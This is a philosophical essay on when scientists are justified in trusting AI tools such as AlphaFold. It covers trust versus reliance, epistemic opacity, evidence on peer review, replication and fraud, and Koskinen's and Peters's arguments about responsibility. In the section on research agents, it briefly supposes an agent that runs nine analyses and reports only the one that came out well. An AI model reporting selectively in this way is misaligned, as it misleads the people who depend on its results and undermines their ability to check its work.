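# Justified trust in AI tools used in science: validation, robustness and explanation as grounds

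## Trust, reliance and opacity

Scientists in many fields now do part of their work with artificial intelligence, mostly machine-learning models, which get their behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Such models predict the shapes of proteins, sort medical images and propose new materials. Some language models, connected to other software, plan and carry out whole stretches of an investigation. Nobody, including their builders, can fully follow how these systems arrive at a given output. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the reasons for belief, ask what could justify a researcher in relying on such a tool. Much of the debate depends on what "trust", "reliance" and "opacity" mean, and authors use these words differently.

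A biologist wants to block an enzyme with a drug. She needs the enzyme's three-dimensional shape to find a pocket where a small molecule might bind, but nobody has measured it. So she runs the enzyme's sequence through AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, picks a pocket on the predicted structure, and spends the next year making compounds to fit it. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public store of protein structures. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) points out that filling it took decades of experimental work. AlphaFold has done very well on proteins whose shapes experimenters already knew, but her enzyme is not one of them. If the pocket isn't there, she will have wasted a year of work.

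The biologist is certainly relying on the prediction. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a definition from the epistemologist Sanford Goldberg: to rely on a person, artefact or natural process to do something is to act on the supposition that it will. The supposition need not be a belief, so the biologist may have real doubts about the pocket and still plan her year around it. Reasoning on such a supposition also counts as reliance. Hardly anyone disputes that people can rely on machines in this sense.

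### What trust adds

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. The usual starting point is a test from the moral philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Reliance can also continue after trust has ended. A shopper who learns that somebody has poisoned food at the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there, now relying on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards rather than on anyone's good will.

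Suppose the pocket turns out not to exist. If the structure came from AlphaFold, the biologist has had bad luck or shown bad judgement, whereas a colleague who made it up and claimed to have measured it has betrayed her. The structure is equally wrong in both cases and she loses the same year, but she can hold someone responsible only in the second.

Accounts of trust differ in how much moral and emotional weight they give it, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, arranges them on a scale from thick to thin. On Baier's very thick account, to trust is to depend on another person's good will and accept that this person could harm you. That seems too demanding for many ordinary cases. People trust a pilot without supposing that she cares about them, so the philosopher Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. On her account, to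 trust someone to do something is to take her to have a commitment to do it and to rely on her to keep it. Writers apply the labels "thick" and "thin" differently, so the labels are of little use unless the writer also says what the trusted party has to be. Bruynseels and colleagues call Hawley's account "thin", but it is fairly thick by Koskinen's measure because it still requires someone capable of making a commitment.

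The thinnest accounts of trust allow people to trust objects. On the "entitlement account" in Nickel's (2011) *Trust in Technological Systems*, to trust a thing is to be willing to rely on it while holding both that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to its performance. Nickel denies that trust in a car is really trust in its makers, because a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and the manufacturer's employees do not fire it. The entitlement condition separates trust from mere reliance. A gambler who bet on heads is not entitled to be angry with a coin that comes down tails, but may fairly be annoyed with a coin that fails to register in a vending machine, because coins are supposed to register there. By this standard the biologist could trust AlphaFold, because it is meant to predict structures.

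C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. A climber who trusts her rope has put its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since there is nothing else to stand on, but tests each foothold first and so does not trust it. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among several and does not mean it to replace Baier's. He treats it as a disposition that comes in degrees, so a climber can inspect her rope now and then and still trust it. He also thinks people can feel betrayed by objects. They make trusted objects part of their own thinking and acting, and when one fails they feel something like what they feel when their memory or their hands fail them. But feeling betrayed by a rope does not make the rope answerable to anyone.

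A related proposal defines trust by something an observer could measure instead of by an attitude. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring and distinguish three forms. Simple trust is a readiness to rely without monitoring, with no belief about whether the trusted party deserves trust. Reflective trust is only the belief that the trusted party deserves it. Paradigmatic trust combines the readiness and the belief. Ferrario's later paper defines trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system, given the effort they spend monitoring it and their confidence in its reliability. This definition implies that all reliance involves some trust. The muddy field is a possible counterexample, because the walker relies completely but seems not to trust at all, although Ferrario could answer that the walker's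 trust is very small.

For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish two senses of trust. Trust in the thick sense is reliance on an agent whom others can hold responsible and who could betray that trust. Trust in the thin sense is willingness to rely on something, whether or not it is an agent, without checking it each time. A biologist can trust AlphaFold only in the thin sense, and Koskinen argues that this is a problem for science.

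### Trusting, deserving trust, having reason to trust

Nguyen and Nickel mainly describe an attitude. Koskinen distinguishes the question of whether a scientist can feel trust towards an instrument from the question of when a responsible scientist may act on that feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Trust can be rational, because good evidence supports it, even when the person trusted does not deserve it.

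So there are three things to ask about the biologist. Does she trust the predictor? Does it deserve trust for this enzyme? And does she have good reason to think so? Ferrario and Loi imagine several physicians using a diagnostic AI, and with a few details filled in, their cases show that a yes to any one of these questions is compatible with a no to the other two:

- An enthusiast stops checking the outputs because colleagues speak well of the system and the screen is pleasant to use. Suppose the system is in fact poor. He trusts it, it does not deserve it, and he has no good reason to think it does.
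- A newcomer started work a few days ago and has never used the system, which happens to be excellent. She checks everything. The system deserves trust, but she neither gives it nor has any grounds yet for giving it.
- A careful physician has read strong test results. Since then, unknown to anyone in the hospital, a change to the scanner has spoiled the system's accuracy. He has good reason to think well of a tool that no longer merits it, and because he goes over every output anyway, he does not trust it in the thin sense either.

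Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, presumably for the ordinary reasons people trust doctors, but they did not know she was unqualified. Conversely, prejudice about a speaker's sex, race or class can lead a listener to doubt someone who deserves belief.

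Justified trust is trust held for reasons that bear on whether the trusted party or tool deserves it for the task in hand. For example, good reasons to trust the overall fold of a predicted protein may not be good reasons to trust the exact shape of one pocket. Ferrario and Loi add the condition that users should check less because they believe the tool is trustworthy, and should believe this because it is. A physician who has read good test results and would still like to check the outputs, but is not free to, does not meet this condition, because the lack of checking has nothing to do with how good the tool is.

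Reasons for trusting a tool matter even when the tool deserves trust. Nickel considers an objection from Plato's *Meno*, that a traveller whose opinion about the road to Larissa is right only by luck gets there as surely as one who knows the way. He replies, as Plato does, that people easily give up opinions they have no reasons for. Someone who trusts a website only because her friends have had no trouble with it will drop it when one friend blames it for a leak that was the friend's own fault, while someone who knows that an independent body has checked the site will hesitate. The biologist also needs reasons she can give to referees and to the people who will build on her results.

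### Dependence and opacity

Her belief about the pocket rests on work she did not do. Epistemic dependence means needing someone else's work, or a tool's output, as part of one's reasons for a belief. It is opaque when one could not check the work oneself. This is not special to AI. If a crystallographer, who works out structures from the way crystals scatter X-rays, had sent her a measured structure, she probably could not have checked that either. But he and others in his field could have, and she could have learned to with enough time.

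The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave this difference its standard formulation in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* exactly when X does not know, at *t*, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. X can sometimes overcome opacity through study, but not essential opacity, because it comes from the kind of creature X is. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and to some extent on who is judging. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count.

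Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Large collaborations also produce results that no single member understands from end to end, but each part is understood by someone in the group, whereas a simulation has parts that nobody understands. Koskinen extends the point to machine-learning models, which are black boxes even to their developers.

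Secrecy causes a different kind of opacity, which disclosure can end. A bank may refuse to tell a loan applicant how its software scored her, but it could choose to explain. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without the source code and released the code six months later, after academics had objected and some had begun work on more open alternatives. This kind of disclosure lets outsiders run a program, probe it and look for faults, but it does not make the program transparent in Humphreys's sense. Even with all the code and every learned number, the biologist still could not trace how millions of small operations added up to that pocket.

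Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits at all, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. San Pedro's point is a reminder that an essentially opaque process can still be partly known, which is often overlooked. A process is essentially opaque if a human cannot know *all* the relevant elements, but a human may still know many of them, such as what data went into training or on which sorts of protein the errors cluster. Opacity alone also does not settle whether it is reasonable to rely on a tool. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that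 the display is accurate.

### Three kinds of tool

AlphaFold is a predictor. Like classifiers, which sort cases into kinds such as "tumour" and "no tumour", predictors are used to answer questions that already have an answer. An enzyme has a shape whether or not anyone measures it, and AlphaFold's output is either close to that shape or not. The difficulty is knowing whether a tool that was accurate on old cases will be accurate on a new one.

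Generative scientific models produce something that did not exist before, such as a protein that no organism makes. There is no original to compare it with, so researchers have to make it and test what it does. When the output is text, the risk is that it reads well but is false. Bruynseels and colleagues cite Galactica, a model that Meta trained on a large body of scientific literature and that had trouble producing reliable scientific claims. Generative models are not sharply separated from predictive ones, and both can produce results much faster than researchers test them. Bruynseels and colleagues also describe a deep-learning search that predicted nearly a million new antibiotics. Researchers tested a hundred of them, and many worked against pathogens in the laboratory.

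A research agent is a language-model system that carries out several steps of an investigation by itself, such as searching the literature, choosing a statistical method, writing and running the code, and drafting the conclusion. Whoever uses the result depends on every choice the agent made, including those that do not appear in the final text. If the agent ran nine analyses and reported only the one that came out well, rechecking the reported figure will not reveal the other eight. Some choices, such as how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, also involve values, and a human colleague would have to answer for making them.

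Researchers can check in several ways whether they should rely on a tool of any of these kinds. Validation means comparing the tool's outputs with observations or other independent facts about the world, as when a laboratory measures the enzyme's structure and compares it with the predicted one. Verification means checking that a result or a program is correct by a stated standard, most strictly with a computer-checked proof. Robustness is the stability of a tool's performance, or of a conclusion, when inputs, conditions or methods change. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. For opaque models it is usually *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces it afterwards.

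## What grounds trust in human scientists

A biologist who takes a protein structure from a crystallographer usually cannot check it, but hardly anyone would call her careless for building on it. Some of the reasons people give to justify her trust are about the crystallographer himself, such as his training and honesty, while others are about the institutions around him. People often compare AI tools with colleagues like him, so it matters how good those reasons are.

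### Hardwig's argument

Most philosophical work on this question goes back to John Hardwig. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the many things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them.

Suppose that A has evidence for a claim, *p*, and that B has none but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing *p*. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too. B's reasons are unusual because they are about A. They show that A has done the necessary work, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself. A crystallographer's data, for example, do not improve when more biologists learn that he is competent. A chain of such reasons therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig denies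 that B's reasons count as indirect evidence for *p*, but says that most of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's.

Someone who relies on a scientist's finding may lack the training to repeat or judge the work, and may not even understand it. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, suspected that he could never master the evidence for relativity. He still thinks it can be rational to believe the scientist. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. A person can look into the scientist's standing, but mostly by asking other experts, and so comes to depend on them too.

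Hardwig then argues that scientists rely on one another much as lay people rely on experts. His example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups and went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on it. Hardwig writes that many authors of such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. A physicist who lived long enough to do the whole experiment alone would finish long after better techniques had made the result obsolete.

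Hardwig sees two ways the result might be known. Individual members might know it "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the team might know it, so that its members can say "we know" but none of them can say "I know". In 1985 he left the choice to his readers. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he defended vicarious knowledge.

In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) sets out Hardwig's 1991 argument by elimination. Anyone who denies that people can know things vicariously must accept one of three alternatives: there is no knowledge in fields with too much evidence for one person, people can know something while ignoring most of the best evidence for it, or only groups know. Hardwig finds the first two implausible and puts the third aside. An individual scientist's knowledge then rests partly on trust in the competence and honesty of colleagues.

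Kappel thinks this argument misses the point at which trust comes in. If A knows that B knows *p*, A can easily infer that *p* is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. A does not need trust for this, because A already knows that B has done her part. In a real collaboration, A often does not know this and merely has no sign that B has failed to do her part. Kappel believes Hardwig really had this situation in mind. On Kappel's account, trust is a disposition to believe what a source reports without first reasoning about the source. It can give knowledge if it discriminates between good and bad sources and gives way to contrary evidence. A physicist who would have believed anyone wearing a laboratory badge does not meet that condition, even if the person he asked was right.

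Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that collaboration does not require trust. He defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that she has good reasons for it, and relying on it as assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. Neither definition involves betrayal. A baseball manager puts a hitter in the line-up even though the best hitters fail more often than they succeed, and Machery thinks scientists could similarly treat reports as things that might well be right. He accepts that scientists usually trust each other, but argues that science could go on if they found they shouldn't.

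Machery seems right that a scientist can plan her work around a report she only half believes. But a colleague who fabricates data isn't trying to report on the basis of good reasons, so even reliance, the weaker attitude Machery describes, requires some evidence about intentions. He accepts this, and says that reliance is justified when it rests on cues that actually indicate competence and intention. Scientists therefore need such cues whichever attitude they take.

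### Where the reasons come from

According to "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (Hardwig 1991), a trustworthy scientist must be honest, competent, conscientious and realistic about what she does and doesn't know (discussed in Rolin, *Trust in Science*, 2020). No single practice gives evidence of all four qualities.

Training and credentials are mostly evidence of competence. An outsider can infer from a doctorate that people who knew the subject examined the candidate and passed her. Rolin reports that Stephen Turner compares such certificates to goods in a market. Universities, journals and funders have a motive to certify carefully, because their credibility depends on it. This motive weakens if a few of them come to dominate.

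A track record is better evidence about the individual. If other people have built on a scientist's results for twenty years and the results have held up, she is probably competent and careful, and she would have needed a lot of luck to get that far by making things up. Newcomers have no such record, and reputation does not always match merit. Rolin's *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) objects to Hardwig on the ground that a scientist's credibility may not reliably reflect her trustworthiness.

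An experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, *Nobel and Novice* (2022), measured how an author's prominence affects peer review. A Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher had written a finance paper together. The experimenters sent it to reviewers with only the laureate's name on it, only the junior researcher's, or neither. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the junior researcher's.

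Documentation lets other people check the work later. Koskinen points out that scientists are not fully aware of their own background assumptions, so a good record can expose mistakes that even an honest researcher could not have reported. A record also gives some reason to trust the work even when nobody checks it, because the chance of being checked makes careless or dishonest work riskier for the researcher. This holds only if the record is complete enough to check and accessible to others.

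Peer review adds the judgement of a few experts who had no part in the work. If they find no serious fault, that is some evidence that there is no obvious one. Rolin cites Karen Frost-Arnold's point that reviewers mainly consider whether a paper is original, significant, clear and well argued. They do not audit each stage of the research, and a paper with invented data can meet all of those criteria.

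Replication gives a more direct reason to believe *p*. When a second laboratory repeats an experiment and gets the same result, the case for *p* itself gets stronger, whatever anyone thinks of the first laboratory. But scientists don't do it often, because it costs money and delays other work, and because journals and employers reward novelty more. Hardwig says that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems fishy.

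Sanctions are meant to make honesty serve scientists' interests. Some philosophers think sanctions alone could ground trust, so that a scientist would need to consider only her colleagues' interests, not their characters. Frost-Arnold objects that this requires somebody to detect every fraud and punish it effectively, and journal editors and university administrators often lack the power to punish. Closer surveillance could also backfire if scientists took it as a sign of disrespect and stopped trying to live up to others' expectations. Hardwig himself thought that no institutions are "people-proof".

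The philosopher Helen Longino puts more weight on what happens after publication. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and later work, she argues that criticism makes a community's conclusions objective if the community meets four norms:

- There are recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and criticism there gets something like the standing of original research.
- The community takes up criticism, meaning that beliefs and practices change in response to it over time.
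- There are public standards that critics can appeal to, so that a criticism amounts to more than a difference of taste.
- Intellectual authority is equal, in the sense that power or social position does not decide whose arguments count. In her later work Longino calls this equality "tempered", since people do differ in expertise.

A community that meets these norms gives outsiders a reason to believe what it agrees on, because the view has survived objections from people who were free to make them and had some chance of being heard. If a field has ignored some of its members, outsiders have less reason to believe what it agrees on. The reviewers in Huber's experiment broke the fourth norm by treating the same paper so differently depending on the author's name.

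All of these practices depend on further people. Sanford Goldberg, whom Koskinen quotes, says that scientists depend on a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". Outsiders also have to trust the diligence and honesty of the people in this network, who include referees, editors, examiners and fraud investigators. This isn't circular, because a reader who relies on a referee as well as an author has better grounds for trust than one who relies on the author alone. But the referee adds very little if the two are likely to fail together, for example because they are friends.

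Susann Wagenknecht observed and interviewed natural scientists at a Danish university in 2010 and 2011 to find out how much scientists take on trust. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's “Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust”*, summarises her findings. The scientists rarely believed something on trust alone. They questioned their colleagues and noted how well those colleagues could explain themselves. They also compared reported results with what they already knew, asked for second opinions and sometimes watched the work. Trust grew slowly, through working together.

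The kind of dependence limits how far such questioning can go. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), Wagenknecht calls dependence "translucent" when a scientist could have done a colleague's part herself but left it to him because they had divided the work. A chemist questioning another chemist is well placed to notice a weak answer. If she questions a statistician, and her dependence is opaque, she may only notice that he sounds confident. The scientists Wagenknecht studied got on well and published a lot together, so her study offers little evidence about how people handle colleagues they distrust.

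Honesty may be a special case. Rolin replies to Wagenknecht that scientists look for evidence of a colleague's competence but mostly take honesty for granted until something casts doubt on it. She thinks this is right, partly because evidence about character is never complete and partly because it would be wrong to suspect a colleague without cause. That seems a fair description of how decent research groups work, but the practice leaves them exposed to a liar who is competent enough to answer all their questions.

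### Agreeing on how much error to accept

Even honest and competent scientists can differ over how much evidence is enough. Making a test less prone to false alarms makes it miss more real effects, unless researchers collect more data, which takes time and money. The right balance depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A toxicologist who worries most about poisoning people will accept more false alarms than one who worries most about banning a useful chemical. This is the problem of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

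The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that this makes trust in scientists partly moral, because whoever uses a result depends on someone else's value judgements. Readers can't ask every author about her values, so his solution is for research communities to set conventions. If everyone in a field uses the same threshold, readers know roughly what risks an author took, even if they would have preferred a different threshold. A scientist who departs from the convention without saying so misleads her readers, even if every number in her paper is accurate. One of Wilholt's examples is research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies that found no harm had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen.

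The best-known convention of this sort comes from statistics. In many fields, researchers call a result significant when data at least as extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed adding a 20% limit on the chance of missing a real effect of a specified size. Arslan and Zenker (2024) argue that Cohen's convention can look reasonable to an individual researcher and still be unreasonable for a whole field, given how seldom published estimates replicate. Cohen's reason for choosing 20% was that researchers can't afford larger samples. Arslan and Zenker think this explains the figure but doesn't justify it.

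To judge how far to believe a significant result, a reader needs some idea of what share of the field's hypotheses are true, as well as the error rates of its tests. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and everyone keeps to Cohen's limits. The tests will detect 80 of the 100 real effects and give false positives for 5% of the other 900, which is 45. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false, although nobody has done anything wrong. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses had been true, there would have been 400 correct positives and 25 false ones, so only about 6% of the positive results would have been false.

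### How well the practices work

Several research teams have tested peer review by planting errors in papers. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious drug trial report containing 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 15 who recommended acceptance found about 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found about 39%.

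The *British Medical Journal* ran similar tests on its own reviewers. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper and got 221 reviews, which mentioned an average of two. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training in between, but it made little difference.

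These counts may understate a bit how many errors reviewers notice, since someone who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest. The experiments are also fairly old, and all of them come from medicine. If each of three reviewers caught about 30% of serious errors, and they missed errors independently, a given error would get past all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The real figure is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see tends to be hard for the others. All of the planted errors were also visible on the page, whereas invented data may leave no visible sign in a paper.

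Replication projects come closer to measuring how often published findings hold up. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average about half as large. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large on average, and 13 replicated.

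In *Investigating the Replicability of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (2026), the largest replication project in these fields, Andrew Tyner and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers that 54 journals had published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers (49%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction. The team also tried other definitions of success, thirteen in all, and got rates from 29% to 75%. The share of papers that fail to replicate therefore depends on how replication is defined. A single failed replication also doesn't show that the original claim was false, since the second team may have made a mistake or some difference in the participants may have mattered.

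Replication results in laboratory biology have been no better. Timothy Errington and colleagues, in *Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021), managed to repeat 50 experiments from 23 influential papers, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) had a network of laboratories repeat common types of biomedical experiment from Brazilian papers. It obtained valid replications of 47 experiments, and between 15% and 45% of these replicated successfully, depending on the criterion.

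Errington's team had planned to repeat 193 experiments but could not design a protocol for any of them from the published paper alone, and about a third of the original authors were unhelpful or didn't reply. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested data for 1,792 papers whose data were listed as available on request, and received any for only 7% of them. In these fields, at least, the documentation is often inadequate for the later checks it should allow.

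More encouragingly, before Camerer's team ran its replications, it had other researchers bet on the results. The prices implied that 63% would succeed, and 62% did. The bettors were also mostly right about which ones would succeed. Scientists who read a paper with some care can evidently judge it better than they could from the journal's name alone, which fits Kappel's idea of trust that discriminates and what Wagenknecht saw in Denmark.

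Fraud is harder to measure because the people who commit it hide it. Daniele Fanelli (2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. A Dutch survey by Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) used a method in which chance decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a fixed reply, so that no single answer incriminates anyone. The survey estimated that about 4% had fabricated data and about 4% had falsified data in the previous three years. Only about one in five invited scientists took part, and nobody knows whether the others were more or less honest.

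Other researchers have looked at the papers themselves. Elisabeth Bik and colleagues (2016) inspected 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and found problematic duplicated images in 3.8%, at least half of them with features suggesting deliberate manipulation. John Carlisle (2021), an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal. He identified false data in 2% of trials when he had only the manuscript, and in 44% when he also had the spreadsheet of individual patient data. The journal had not requested spreadsheets at random, so the 44% figure can't be applied to trials in general. Still, the difference is large enough that a reader with only the manuscript was probably missing much of the false data.

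The surveys describe individuals who cheat, but paper mills, businesses that manufacture papers and sell places in the list of authors, do it on an industrial scale. Reese Richardson and colleagues, in *The Entities Enabling Scientific Fraud at Scale Are Large, Resilient, and Growing Rapidly* (2025), estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every year and a half, compared with about fifteen years for the scientific literature as a whole. They also found that some editors, who are among the police in Goldberg's terms, were part of the problem. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had handled 1.3% of all the papers but 30% of the retracted ones.

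Baptiste Scancar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise titles and abstracts like those of retracted paper-mill articles, and ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged almost 10% of them, which suggests that paper-mill articles may be common in cancer research. A flag only means that the wording is similar, so some of these papers will be genuine.

Punishment can be severe for the few scientists caught in misconduct. Andrew Stern and colleagues (2014) followed American researchers after official findings of misconduct and found that their output of papers fell by a median of about 92%. But the case for sanctions also depends on detection, and Frost-Arnold's doubts about that look well founded, since far more scientists admit to fabrication in surveys than ever face an inquiry. Customers of paper mills may also worry less about their reputations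 than established researchers would.

The replication figures come from social science and laboratory biomedicine, so they may not apply to Hardwig's particle physicists. Even within one field, there are much stronger grounds for believing a result that several laboratories have used and criticised for years than one from a single new paper. The individual scientists may be equally reliable, but more people have had the chance to find a mistake in the older result, so a good part of the justification comes from the community.

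Comparisons between AI tools and human scientists should therefore use the measured performance of human practices, for the same kind of claim and with the same checks. If a referee would catch only about a third of the serious errors, the lack of peer review is a weak objection to a tool's output. Matching the published literature is also a weak recommendation for a tool in a field where half the findings fail to replicate. But error rates don't measure responsibility, and Koskinen argues that opaque AI tools break the networks of trust between scientists because nobody can hold a tool responsible.

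## Whether AI tools can be trusted or only relied on

Koskinen thinks that scientists now depend on AI tools in a way that would be acceptable only if they could trust the tools in the thick sense, which nobody can do. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view. She says that most philosophers who study scientific collaboration accept it, including Hardwig and Wilholt. On this view, scientists who divide up their work have to trust one another to be honest and careful, and their communities have to keep that trust reasonable through training, criticism and review. Koskinen finds the view convincing, but she doubts that anyone can reconcile it with how scientists now use AI.

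### Koskinen's argument

Her reasoning comes to this:

1. When a scientist depends on work that she could not check herself, this is acceptable only if she has good grounds for trusting some accountable person to have done it properly.
2. An instrument that she doesn't understand can meet this condition, because somebody else understands it, answers for it and deserves her trust.
3. Many AI tools are essentially opaque, so nobody fully understands how they work, and nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.
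4. The tools cannot take responsibility for themselves.
5. So a scientist who depends on such a tool has nobody to trust for its workings, and her reliance on it is blind.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account of AI-based science that fits both the practice and the necessary trust view. She does not conclude that scientists should stop using AI, or that its results are probably wrong. She also exempts some uses. If a chemist gets an idea for a molecule from a neural network, then makes and tests the molecule without the network's help, the network's opacity does no harm because the network is not part of the evidence. Similarly, the argument does not apply to the biologist who picked a pocket on a predicted structure if she later measures the structure, but it does if she publishes the prediction as her reason for believing in the pocket.

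### Trusting people and depending on things

The usual reasons for requiring thick trust concern the ways people can wrong one another. A colleague can invent data, steal an idea, or claim to have done a tedious check he skipped. AlphaFold has no motive to fake a structure, so the biologist needs no assurance about its honesty. Koskinen herself says it was a contingent fact that scientists used to depend opaquely only on agents who could answer for their work. If she is right, philosophers developed the necessary trust view with people in mind, and extending it to everything a scientist depends on requires a further argument.

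One of the reasons, Wilholt's point about inductive risk, does apply to tools. An image classifier also makes some trade-off between false alarms and misses, and it cannot be held responsible for that trade-off. Much of Koskinen's argument depends on this point.

Her claim about instruments is plausible for most of the history of science. She says that people who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and that the user of a complicated microscope trusts whoever designed it. For a very large instrument such as the Hubble Space Telescope, the "somebody" who is trusted has to be a team.

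Medicine seems to allow another way of meeting the condition. Nobody knows exactly how paracetamol lowers a fever, but doctors reasonably rely on it because trials have shown that it does. Koskinen could answer that paracetamol treats patients and does not produce evidence. But researchers also use drugs in experiments, for example to switch off a process in a cell, and then they depend on the drug for evidence. A good record of what the drug does can be enough even if its mechanism is unclear. So having someone who understands a tool may be the usual way to justify depending on it, but not the only way.

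### Peters on taking responsibility

The most direct objection to the argument challenges its step from opacity to a lack of responsibility. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first limits the argument's scope by noting that many machine-learning models, such as decision trees and simple regressions, are transparent. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who finds that these models often do about as well as deep neural networks when the data are well structured. That helps a researcher whose data are a table of blood tests. It probably helps less with raw images, which do not come as a short list of meaningful features, and Koskinen is mainly concerned with deep networks anyway.

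Peters then distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. On a demanding reading, a person has to understand everything inside the system that affects its output. On a weaker reading, she has to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures, which developers can do with an opaque model. Peters thinks Koskinen's argument needs the demanding reading, and that people who hold the necessary trust view can reject it.

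One of his two examples is that parents are answerable for the damage their three-year-old does, although they often have no idea why the child did it and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI. This seems to me to miss Koskinen's point. Scientists need someone to vouch for a classifier's output, and a parent who pays for a broken window is not vouching for the child's story about how it broke.

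The other example, scientists' own thinking, is harder to answer. Koskinen grants that scientists do not fully understand their own thinking. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions, which is absurd. Peters infers that scientists are trustworthy because they keep to norms that other people can enforce through methodological training, reporting guidelines and outside checks. Developers and independent auditors could set up similar controls for AI systems. Peters adds that Koskinen's position would let developers disclaim responsibility for a product by pointing out that nobody understands it.

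Koskinen had partly anticipated the point about human opacity. In science, she says, a claim has to rest on a justification that others can examine, but that justification need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. A historian may remember an event vividly, but her colleagues won't accept the memory without question. When a claim comes from an opaque classifier, scientists may have no independent justification to offer, only a rough reconstruction of what the network did.

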